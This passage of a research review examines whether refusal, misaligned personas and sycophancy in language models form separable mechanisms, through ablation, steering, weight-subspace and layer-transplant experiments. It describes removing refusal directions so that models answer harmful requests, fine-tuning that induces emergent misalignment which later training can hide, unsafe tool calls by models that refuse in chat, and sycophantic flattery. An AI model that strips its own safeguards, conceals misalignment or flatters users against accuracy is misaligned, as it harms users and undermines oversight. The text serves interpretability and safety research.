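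As a control, they replaced the 16 features with random mixtures that spanned the same subspace and had the same total. The original features were more additive in all 18 combinations of model and task, but the advantage varied:

| Model and task | SAE features | Random mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, subject–verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying a name | 0.059 | 0.166 |
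| Gemma-3 4B, John and Mary | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B, comparing numbers | 0.065 | 0.066 |

On the full set of prompts, the typical unexplained share ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%, so SAE features are fairly additive, but none of the 18 combinations would meet a 1% limit. Adding pairwise terms improved the predicted ranking of subsets in every case. An SAE's reconstruction accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the additive model ranked subsets, so measuring reconstruction cannot replace this test.

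The result depends on the choice of layer. For name copying in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share was 18% at layer 8 and 2% at layer 24. Random mixtures usually became more additive in later layers too, probably because fewer layers remained to combine them. A tester who removes features only near the end of the network will therefore tend to find independence.

Adding features can produce larger interactions than removing them. Ma and colleagues also took 16 published features for steering Llama-3.1-8B, spread over 16 layers, and added them in 1,024 combinations. An additive model failed to predict 64% of the variance in accuracy on 1,400 exam questions, and including pairwise terms reduced this to 39%.

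Ma and colleagues chose different features for each prompt in the removal experiments, whereas a claim about modules needs fixed groups. To adapt the test, a tester can:

1. Choose two groups of features on one set of prompts. Prefer features that reappear in several training runs, and use whole subspaces where single features do not.
2. Apply the four-run test to the two groups on new prompts, at the earliest layer where both are present. Leave the unexplained remainder in place, and measure both behaviours in logits.
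3. Compare the interaction with a margin fixed in advance, and with the results for random mixtures and for other features of similar frequency and strength.
4. Vary the two concepts in the prompt itself, to find interactions that earlier layers have already computed.
5. Repeat the test with a dictionary of a different size, in case the features have absorbed the interaction.

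## Is refusal separable from the rest of the model?

Researchers have studied refusal more closely than any other safety behaviour inside language models. When people call it separable, they may mean any of four things:

- A few directions in the activations control whether the model refuses.
- The model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse.
- Safety training occupies its own region of the weights.
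- Changing refusal leaves the model's other abilities intact.

Evidence that refusal is separable in one sense does not show that it is separable in others. For example, a single direction in the model's activations could control refusal even if the weights that produce it are also used for many other tasks.

### From one direction to several

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled refusal in the chat models they studied. They found it by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Removing the direction made the models answer requests they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These results show that the direction affects refusal, but not that it is the only one that does or that nothing else depends on it.

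Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for refusal directions instead of comparing average activations. The search favoured directions that control refusal and penalised those that change answers to harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few perpendicular directions in which no weight is negative. As the researchers added dimensions, more of the directions in a cone had little effect, so five is a rough count.

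Two perpendicular refusal directions were not independent, because removing either one weakened the other in later layers. The researchers therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that roughly met this criterion and still affected refusal.

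The criterion tests whether removing one direction changes how strongly the other is present, but not whether their effects on the output are additive. Later layers can still combine the two directions so that their effects interact, as with perpendicular sparse features.

Wollschläger and colleagues removed several of these directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose with each added direction, and with four or more it exceeded the share for the single averaged direction. They call the improvements additive, but the rising share shows only that each extra direction contributes something. They did not measure the interaction between directions.

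In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including some unrelated to safety, such as refusals of requests that are too vague or beyond the model's capabilities. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control over whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how they make it word the refusal.

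That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because at the reported strengths both refusal rates were close to their maximum, where the effects of any strong intervention would look alike. Removing the safety direction was more informative, because it nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of about 0.3 to 0.5 on vague, unanswerable and unsupported requests. This is half of a double dissociation, which also requires a direction whose removal stops those other refusals but leaves safety refusals intact.

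Good evidence therefore supports the claim that a small subspace can control safety refusals, but it contradicts the stronger claim that one direction accounts for all refusal.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also decline questions whose answers they cannot know. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unknowable, another asks in similar words about something real but sensitive, and each has a control that the model should answer. Subtracting the controls gave one direction for each kind of refusal in three chat models and in versions of them trained further on both kinds of refusal.

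The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Son and colleagues also divided each direction into a shared part, with a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and a specific part, with a length of 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths are not additional evidence, because they follow from the cosine similarity *c*. The shared part has length √((1 + *c*)/2), so it makes up about 85% to 90% of each direction's squared length.

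The overlap was asymmetric. Probes trained on safety refusals distinguished knowledge refusals from their controls with 80% to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing scores 50%. The parts specific to each kind of refusal became detectable mainly in the last layers, and adding them changed the reason the model gave for refusing. Son and colleagues infer that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

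Most of this evidence shows which information is available in the activations. The ablation of ten attention heads measured movement along the knowledge-specific direction, not whether the model still refused. A direct test would remove the part shared by both kinds of refusal and check that both fail, then remove the part specific to each kind and check that only that kind changes. Until someone does this, an auditor who alters safety refusals should assume that this may also change how often the model answers "I don't know".

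### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

According to *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness at the user's instruction and refusal at a later token, and that the two representations can diverge when a prompt gets past the safeguards.

Whether a model's representations of harm and refusal look separate depends on where researchers measure them. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured both just before the model's reply. They found the harm direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests the model refused with those it answered. In five models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69 to 0.86, so they largely coincide at that point. They could still look separate at the instruction if the model carries information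 about harm from there to the place where it decides whether to refuse.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested what the refusal decision depends on in the open model OLMo-3-7B. The experiment swapped activations between 42 pairs of matched requests, but only within a subspace that represents moral content. The table gives the fraction of the full swap's effect that each restricted swap reproduced.

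| Directions swapped | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Swapping a single harmfulness direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harmfulness but not on most other moral content, whereas moral judgement depends on much more of that content.

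Unusually for this field, Reblitz-Richardson set a tolerance in advance. Refusal would count as depending only on harmfulness if its effect was within 0.10 of the harmfulness direction's value of 0.33, or between 0.23 and 0.43. The estimate of 0.24 is inside this range, but its 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.41, so an equivalence test would fail even ignoring the uncertainty in the 0.33.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the restricted swap reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on moral judgement, so refusal seems to depend on moral content broadly in that model. Ablation shows the same difference between the two models. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 lowered its refusal rate from 0.25 to zero but changed moral-judgement accuracy by only 0.02. In Llama, removing the refusal direction lowered that accuracy from 0.75 to 0.604, whereas removing random directions left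 it at about 0.747. The claim that ablation affects only refusal therefore fails for moral judgement in Llama. The OLMo-3 result supports the claim better, but that model rarely refused even before ablation.

The results support two distinguishable stages rather than two independent modules. If the decision to refuse depends on the harmfulness signal, the stages work in series, and removing the signal should remove much of the refusal. It is unclear how far the harmfulness direction controls what the model judges to be harmful. Adding the direction reversed 33% of these judgements in Qwen2.5-14B, but a similar result in Llama disappeared in a rerun that controlled for the strength of the intervention.

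### Looking for a safety subspace in the weights

Some defences assume that safety training changes a distinct subspace of the weights, which developers could protect during later training. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which the developer had trained to be helpful and safe:

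Δ_A = *W*_aligned − *W*_base

They then applied singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts ordered by size. The *k* largest parts define a candidate safety subspace, with perpendicular directions *U*ₖ of length 1. They derived a second candidate from base models they had trained only on safe responses.

Next, they trained the aligned models further on 20,000 maths problems, on 4,000 harmful examples, or on a mixture. Each run produced a weight update Δ_T, which they divided in two:

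- the parallel part, *U*ₖ*U*ₖᵀΔ_T, which lies inside the candidate subspace;
- the orthogonal part, Δ_T − *U*ₖ*U*ₖᵀΔ_T, which lies outside it.

They added one part of each update at a time to the aligned model. If the subspace were specific to safety, the parallel part of the harmful update should cause most of the harm, while the parallel part of the maths update should contribute little to maths performance.

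Two controls show what any subspace of the same size would do. One uses *k* random directions from the same decomposition instead of the *k* largest. The other uses *k* directions from the decomposition of a random matrix.

The fraction of an update's squared length inside the subspace grew in proportion to *k*. It was about the same for harmful and maths updates, and for the candidate and both controls, so neither kind of update was concentrated in the candidate subspace. But the effects on behaviour differed. The table shows the results of keeping the parallel part when *k* covers half of the directions. Another language model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

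| Model and measure | Before | Full update | Largest directions | Random choice | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, maths accuracy | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 1.74 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, maths accuracy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, harmfulness | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| Llama-2 7B, maths accuracy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
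| Llama-2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 2.15 |

The largest directions preserved more of both the maths ability and the harmful behaviour than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions make any training more effective and have no special connection to safety.

The reverse experiment used the mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples. Training Qwen-2.5 1.5B on it raised maths accuracy from 0.47 to 0.60 and harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16. Removing more of the candidate subspace from this update lowered both. Maths accuracy fell faster than it did with random removal, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate, so removing the subspace did not selectively remove the harm. Scores on a general exam hardly changed in the two models tested, which rules out a general collapse in ability. The results were similar when the experiments were repeated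 on single layers and after a different method of safety training.

The results support the claim that the directions are "not exclusive to safety" better than the paper's stronger claim that they amplify useful and harmful behaviour equally. In Llama-2 7B, the largest directions kept 52% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 21% and 25% for the controls. For maths they kept 60%, compared with 50% for both controls. In four of the five models, their advantage over randomly chosen directions was larger for harm than for maths. Many of the maths differences are only 0.01 or 0.02, and the tables have no error bars, so the results do not establish a safety subspace. They also do not rule out that the directions affect harm somewhat more than maths, and an equivalence test could have bounded that difference.

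Ponkshe and colleagues also measured the overlap between the main directions of different updates, and found that the harmful and maths updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, since they push safety in opposite directions. The harmful and maths updates may overlap partly because they share a starting point and training settings.

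### Why the weight results need not contradict the directional ones

The directional experiments change the activations of one trained model without changing its weights, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues changed the weights through further training. Many weights in many layers can write to the same direction while also serving other functions, so refusal can be easy to control in the activations without having weights of its own. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist within a given model, but reject the assumption that the directions form a stable subspace that developers can edit without losing what the model has learned.

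They ran one experiment on activations and found that harmful and harmless prompts used overlapping subspaces, but their overlap score can miss a single direction. The score adds up the squared cosines between two sets of perpendicular directions and divides by the size of the smaller set. If harmless prompts use 99 directions and harmful prompts use the same 99 plus one more, the score is 99/99 = 1, which means complete overlap despite the extra direction. The analysis also begins with the directions along which activations vary most, so it could miss a direction with low variance. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found the refusal direction in the lowest tenth by variance.

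The weight experiments also cannot distinguish between two updates that write to the same directions but respond to different inputs. As the formulas are written, the projection acts on only one side of each weight matrix, normally the side that writes the layer's output. Safety might depend on which inputs trigger a change, and these experiments would not detect that dependence.

The evidence counts against the two candidate subspaces that existing defences use, but it does not rule out others. Ponkshe and colleagues also did not remove either candidate from the aligned model itself to test whether the model stopped refusing but could still do maths.

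### Transplanting layers

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) looked for refusal in the weights by copying parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. It used one Qwen-based pair and one Llama-based pair, and kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered.

The larger test used the Qwen pair and 100 such prompts, all of which the trained model refuses and the untrained model answers. Copying all the attention weights from the trained model into the untrained one produced 8 refusals, and copying all the MLP weights produced 61. With the scores of 0 and 100 for the two original models, these results nearly complete a four-run test. The separate gains add up to 69 and the joint gain is 100, an interaction of 31. Selecting prompts on which the two models differ exaggerates this figure,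 and the trained model also contains a few weights that belong to neither group.

The researchers then divided the MLP weights into seven blocks of four layers each. They added the blocks one by one, each time choosing the block that increased refusals most.

| Block, in order of addition | Refusals when copied alone | Change when added to earlier blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (layers 8–11) | 13 | +13 |
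| 5 | 4 to 7 | +16 |
| 6 | 11 | +13 |
| 7 | 7 | +10 |
| 2 | 8 | +2 |
| 4 | 4 to 7 | +10 |
| 1 | 4 to 7 | −3 |

The blocks interact, but the effects partly cancel, so the total looks almost additive. The separate results add up to between 51 and 60 refusals, close to the 61 from all seven blocks together. In the sequence, block 5 contributed at least 9 more refusals after block 3 than it did alone, while block 1 contributed at least 7 fewer. The researchers chose the order on the same prompts, so the early gains are probably somewhat inflated.

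The Llama pair was much further from additive. On one set of 30 prompts, copying the eight blocks separately produced 3 refusals in total, while copying them together produced 21. This could be because refusal is binary, so eight small increases in the logit margin could be additive and still cross the threshold only when combined. Zong and colleagues counted refusals, so their results cannot distinguish this from an interaction in logits.

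The block with layers 8 to 11 ranked first in all six original searches, which covered both pairs and three benchmarks. This is fair evidence that transferable refusal is concentrated in the MLP weights, particularly in that region, but weaker evidence of selectivity. In the Qwen pair, copying all the MLP weights also produced refusals on 33 of 100 harmless prompts that the trained model wrongly refused, compared with 2 for attention. The study counted refusals of harmful and harmless requests but did not measure other abilities. It also tested whether the weights are enough to create refusal in another model, but not whether the trained model needs them to refuse.

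### Refusal in words and in actions

A model that refuses a request in words may still act on it when it has tools. Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched groups of three. In each group, one prompt is ordinary chat, another gives the model tools such as a function for wire transfers, and the third adds pressure to comply. Fixed rules identify unsafe tool calls, such as those that request protected data or skip an authorisation.

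Between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that each model refused in chat led to an unsafe call in the ordinary tool version. The highest figure under pressure was 66%, for Qwen3-14B. That model refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, so a high refusal rate in text is weak evidence of safety in tool use. Safety reminders in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) narrowed the gap in every model but did not close it. The prompts with tools were also worded differently, so the tools may not be the only cause of the gap.

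The refusal direction explains part of the gap. In four of the five models, activations moved less far along this direction when tools were available, and in all five, a lower value along it predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the value from the chat version prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma 3, mostly because the model then made no call. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The direction therefore has more effect on whether a model makes a call than on whether the call is safe.

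These experiments also only partly reproduced the 2024 result. Removing the direction lowered chat refusals in three models and raised them in two. But in four of the five, the chosen direction failed a standard check that removing it barely changes answers to harmless requests. Only Command-R's direction passed, and removing it produced the largest drop in refusals, from 68% to 33%. The increases may therefore be due to badly chosen directions.

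An auditor's claim about refusal has to specify the form of the response as well as the topic of the request. Evidence from text alone cannot support the claim that a refusal module governs an agent's actions.

### Do other abilities survive?

Benchmark scores are the usual evidence that a model's other abilities survive the removal of refusal. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports scores for six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Removing the refusal direction changed five of the scores by at most 0.7 percentage points. The sixth, for Qwen3-32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, while removing a random direction gave 74.8%.

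How reassuring this is depends on the margin. Suppose that for 5% of the questions, the removal changed whether Qwen3-32B answered correctly. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points, and the 90% interval would run from a loss of 3.3 points to a loss of 0.9. That would support the claim that the loss is less than 5 points, but not that it is less than 3. On the same assumption, each of the other five models would meet a margin of 2 points.

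An average over exam subjects can also hide damage to a particular ability. Wollschläger and colleagues tested seven models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Removing the averaged refusal direction lowered scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points. Removing their optimised direction changed refusal about as effectively but lowered scores by only 1.8 to 4.4 points. Some of the damage therefore came from an imprecise direction rather than from the loss of refusal itself. The remaining damage could reflect a real link between refusal and truthfulness, or the optimised direction could still be imprecise.

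These losses and the fall in Llama's moral judgement contradict the general claim that changing refusal leaves other abilities intact. Good evidence supports the narrower claim that scores on knowledge exams change by less than a few points.

### The missing joint test

None of these studies removes two proposed parts separately and together, measures their interaction in logits, and tests that interaction against a margin. To test whether recognising harm is separable from refusal, the parts would be a harmfulness subspace and a refusal subspace, both chosen on prompts not used in the test. The tester would run the model intact, with each subspace removed alone, and with both removed. In each of these four runs, the tester would measure one logit difference for refusing the request and another for labelling it as harmful.

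If the two stages work in series, removing the harmfulness subspace should lower both the refusal and harmfulness margins, while removing the refusal subspace should lower only the refusal margin. If refusal has another source, some of it should remain after the harmfulness subspace is removed. Random subspaces whose removal does equal damage would serve as controls, and the tester would have to check for self-repair before treating a small effect as evidence of independence.

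The existing data sets are rather small for this. With the standard deviation of 1 logit assumed earlier, a margin of 0.2 requires about 215 independent prompts. The 213 sets from Son and colleagues seem nearly enough, but they cover only 20 topics. With a correlation of 0.1 within topics, they would carry about as much information as 108 independent sets. The 42 pairs in the OLMo-3 experiment could never support that margin, because their 90% interval would be 0.51 logits wide.

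## Are misaligned personas and sycophancy separable?

Developers train refusal on purpose, but misaligned personas and sycophancy are side effects they would like to remove. The practical question is whether they can remove them without damaging the rest of the model.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the data matters too. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports has the same effect, as does training that lets a model exploit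 flaws in how its tasks are scored.

One explanation is that the model already represents what kind of person is writing. Training on bad advice shifts this representation towards a reckless or malicious author, which affects answers on every topic. A subspace that carried this persona would be a natural candidate for a module.

### Extracting a persona subspace

Nadaf looked for such a subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The extraction has three steps:

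1. The model answers a prompt under neutral instructions.
2. It processes that answer twice, once after a system prompt that describes the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes a careful writer. The words of the answer are identical both times.
3. Subtracting the average activations of the second pass from those of the first gives a difference vector.

Each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) has 288 vectors, one for each combination of 12 prompts and 24 layers. The four main directions among a domain's vectors span its persona subspace.

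Overlap averaged 0.513 across the six pairs of domains, on the same score that Ponkshe and colleagues used, which runs from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional stream would have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078.

Overlaps can very easily exceed that null. System prompts that varied the writing style gave an overlap of 0.801, and prompts that varied the topic gave 0.455. The comparison with random subspaces therefore shows that the domains share something, but not that they share a persona. Comparing the combined persona subspace with the combined style and topic subspaces gives better evidence. The overlap was 0.182 with style and 0.097 with topic, both under the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf had set in advance.

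### Removing the subspace during training

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing a persona subspace, extracted in the same way, from the activations at three layers. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer to an unrelated question counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

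| Removed during training | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Reckless answers on finance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same size | 27.5% | 89.4% |

The random control subspace has the same number of dimensions but carries much less of the stream's activity, and Nadaf drew only one such subspace. Still, removing the persona subspace made the answers more coherent, so a general breakdown of the model doesn't explain the result. Adding the subspace's main direction to the original model also made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at the strengths that left answers coherent. These results are good evidence that the subspace affects misalignment.

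This result is poor evidence of selectivity, because the intervention also abolished the behaviour that the training was meant to teach. Nadaf had allowed that behaviour to fall by 5 percentage points, and it fell by 90. But the two columns of the table are not independent measures, or "pure" measures in Sternberg's terms. Both come from the same alignment score, with a cutoff of 50 for the finance questions, so anything that makes all answers more aligned must lower both.

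Reckless financial advice may also be part of the misaligned persona, in which case no intervention could remove one and keep the other. Or the model may have lost the ability to portray any bad character, even in fiction. Nadaf had a test for that ability but did not run it on this model, and did not measure general abilities either.

Timing matters too. Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned lowered the rate only from 27.9% to 17.7%.

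### The separability probe

In a separate experiment, Nadaf tested whether a standing tendency towards misalignment can be removed without damaging the ability to portray a bad character on request. Nadaf extracted two subspaces from the original model, one for each. For the standing tendency, the system prompt described either a misaligned or an aligned assistant. For the ability to portray characters, the assistant was always helpful, and the task was to quote either a villain or a neutral character.

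Nadaf then removed the part of the first subspace's main direction that lay inside the second subspace. Between 98.6% and 99.4% of the direction remained, depending on the layer. This is weaker evidence of separation than it may seem, because nearly any two directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular. A random direction would lose, on average, less than 0.1% of its squared length to a four-dimensional subspace.

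The causal test edited the weights that write to the stream at three layers, so that they could no longer write along the remaining direction. Nadaf measured two margins before and after. Each is the log probability of a worse answer minus that of a better one. The broad margin uses a wide range of questions, about a third of which touch on medicine, finance, physical risk or code. The expression margin uses requests such as writing a villain's dialogue. The selectivity statistic is

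selectivity = drop in broad margin − drop in expression margin

so a selective edit would give a clearly positive value.

| Direction removed | Drop in broad margin | Drop in expression margin | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing tendency, after the subtraction | 0.233 | 0.460 | −0.227 |
| Standing tendency, before the subtraction | 0.424 | 0.833 | −0.409 |
| Main direction for portraying characters | 0.048 | 0.799 | −0.751 |

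A random direction gave −0.122. For the direction under test, the 95% interval ran from −0.838 to 0.347, so the result was not positive and did not differ significantly from zero. The last row resembles half of a double dissociation, since that edit damaged the portrayal of characters but did little damage to the broad margin. A developer would want the missing half, an edit that reduces the broad margin but does little damage to the portrayal of characters.

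The edit also barely affected its target. Fine-tuning on bad advice raises the broad margin by about 30 nats, so a drop of 0.233 nats is less than 1% of the change that a defence would have to reverse. The effect of such a weak edit is little evidence of what a stronger one would leave unchanged. The statistic also subtracts margins measured on different prompts, and a one-nat change may not mean the same amount of damage on each.

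The data also don't establish that selectivity is negligible. Nadaf set an equivalence margin of 0.4 standard deviations, or about 1 nat. If each row counts separately, the interval lies inside this margin and the minimum detectable effect is 0.335 standard deviations. But the 195 broad rows come from only 75 prompts, and the 120 expression rows from 24 items. When Nadaf recalculated by prompt, both the interval and the minimum detectable effect exceeded the margin. If the repeated rows added no information, the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.68 standard deviations. One table caption still describes the result as equivalence, but Nadaf withdraws that claim in the main text and appendices.

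Geometric distinctness therefore did not give selective control. One reason, as with refusal, is that many parts of a network can write to the same direction. In another experiment, Nadaf removed the whole persona subspace from the same weights and repeated the extraction. About 97% of the newly extracted directions still lay inside that subspace. When Nadaf added the subspace's main direction back, the smallest tested dose that raised the broad margin by more than 4 nats was the same as in the original model. All of these edits changed the weights using directions found in activations, so their failure does not rule out that editing a better choice of weights could work.

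By examining how three misaligned models had changed during training, Nadaf did find weight directions that affected misalignment. Preventing a new model from changing along these directions lowered the broad margin by 0.541 nats, compared with 0.149 for random directions. It also cut the expression margin from 9.31 to 3.50, compared with 9.56 for random directions. Again, the intervention that reduced misalignment also made the model worse at portraying bad characters.

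### Other work on persona directions

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) also found directions that control misalignment, using sparse features in four open models. Strengthening single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers, and steering could return misaligned models almost to their original rates of misbehaviour. The features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. As with faithful circuits, removing one feature may leave others that control the same behaviour.

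There is better evidence that different kinds of bad training data have a shared effect. The activation changes in Nadaf's three misaligned models, each trained on a different domain, had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes. Training on bad financial advice also raised the misalignment margin on medical questions.

The interaction between domains is less clear, because its sign depended on the outcome measure. Nadaf trained one model on a mixture of four bad domains and compared it with the summed weight changes of four models, each trained on one domain. The mixture had an extra effect of 12.6 nats on the log probability of misaligned answers, the measure chosen in advance. The difference was −9.2 nats on the full margin, which also counts aligned answers.

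The best evidence for selectivity comes from insecure code, where the trained skill is easier to distinguish from a bad character. Nadaf describes experiments by Drake and Eberstadt in which removing a persona direction during training lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6% and preserved the coding skill, while a random control left the rate at 4.4%. The rates are low, so the effect is modest.

The same approach can also increase misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered models away from the direction while training them on bad medical advice. This raised misalignment from about 19% to 28% in a model with 32 billion parameters and from about 24% to 50% in one with 7 billion. Training may overcompensate because steering can push the activation along the direction far below zero, whereas removal sets it to zero. Drake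 and Eberstadt also found that training a small adapter on insecure code produced 3.4% misaligned answers, while training all the weights produced 0.3%.

A low rate of misaligned answers to standard questions also does not prove that the misalignment is gone. *Knowingly Wrong* cites work in which later training on harmless data hid the misalignment from general tests, but it still appeared on prompts resembling the original training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), retrained models at first seemed to resist becoming misaligned again, but this resistance largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the training answers.

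### Three modes of sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, asked whether it has several mechanisms. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure, each with a system prompt telling it to play one of three sycophantic characters or a neutral one:

- Passive affiliative: the character agrees to keep relationships warm and harmonious.
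- Strategic ingratiation: the character agrees and flatters to win approval.
- Defensive conflict-avoidant: the character agrees to avoid a hostile reaction.

Probes identified the mode from the activations with 100% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. This is unsurprising, because the system prompts differed between modes and the activations may only reflect which prompt the model received. Accuracy was still 96.7% in scenarios without these character prompts, although the wording of the scenarios could also have helped the probes.

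As with the personas, the modes had distinct representations, but these did not give much control over the output. Removing a mode's subspace had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer. Adding the subspace to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in output for strategic ingratiation and 86% for passive affiliation, but only 40% for conflict avoidance. The last two figures varied greatly between situations.

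Jain and colleagues also zeroed each of the 96 attention heads in six layers and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. They counted a head as selective for a mode if removing it changed that mode's predictions more than 1.5 times as much as the average for the other two. Twenty-six heads were selective for passive affiliation, and none were selective for either of the other modes.

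Removing each of the six layer 22 heads with published figures disrupted passive affiliation most. This could mean that passive affiliation has its own heads, or just that its predictions are easier to disturb. Heads selective for another mode would have helped to rule out the second explanation. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its tests on GPT-2 small, five heads had larger effects than matched controls on new data, but the evidence that they were specific to one task was not robust.

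### What the joint ablations show

Jain and colleagues next removed heads together and divided the joint KL divergence by the sum of the separate ones.

| Mode | Ratio, six heads | Ratio, ten heads | Effect of ten heads, relative to the full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive affiliative | 0.176 | 0.963 | 4.4% |
| Strategic ingratiation | 0.169 | 1.483 | 1.6% |
| Defensive conflict-avoidant | 0.239 | 1.267 | 1.7% |

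They interpret a ratio near 1 as additive and a higher ratio as evidence that the heads depend on one another. By that reading, the ten heads would be roughly additive for passive affiliation and would interact for the other two modes. But KL divergence is not additive, because for small changes it grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads shift the logits equally in the same direction, without interacting, removing both causes twice the shift and four times the KL divergence of removing one, so the ratio is 2. If their effects are equal and opposite, the ratio is 0.

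Heads with perfectly additive effects on the logits can therefore produce any ratio from 0 to 2 for a pair, or from 0 to 10 for ten heads. Every ratio in the study falls within these limits, so none shows that the heads interact. The ratios also have no confidence intervals.

The same problem affects the heads that Jain and colleagues call mutually substitutable (heads 10 and 11 in layer 22, and head 5 in layer 18). The two in layer 22 had a joint ratio of 0.235, but heads that could replace each other would have a high ratio. Removing both gave a KL divergence of 0.004, less than the 0.011 from removing head 11 alone, so the heads may push the predictions in opposite directions. To look for backups, a tester would have to repeat these ablations and measure a logit margin.

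The abstract says that the modes rely on distinct attention circuitry, but the detailed results describe a largely shared set of heads. The evidence favors one mostly shared mechanism, which also carries information about the mode, over three separate modules.

### Agreement and praise

The evidence for separate mechanisms is stronger when sycophancy is divided by what the model does than by a character's motive. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise of the user. It used questions that the model could answer correctly when the user expressed no opinion.

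In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, which is nearly perpendicular. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that geometry alone does not show that the functions are independent, so they also steered the model along each direction. Steering along a direction strongly changed the corresponding behaviour and had very little effect on the other two. The same pattern appeared in two smaller models.

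The evidence that praise is separable from agreement with false claims is fairly convincing, because steering towards either one did not increase the other much.

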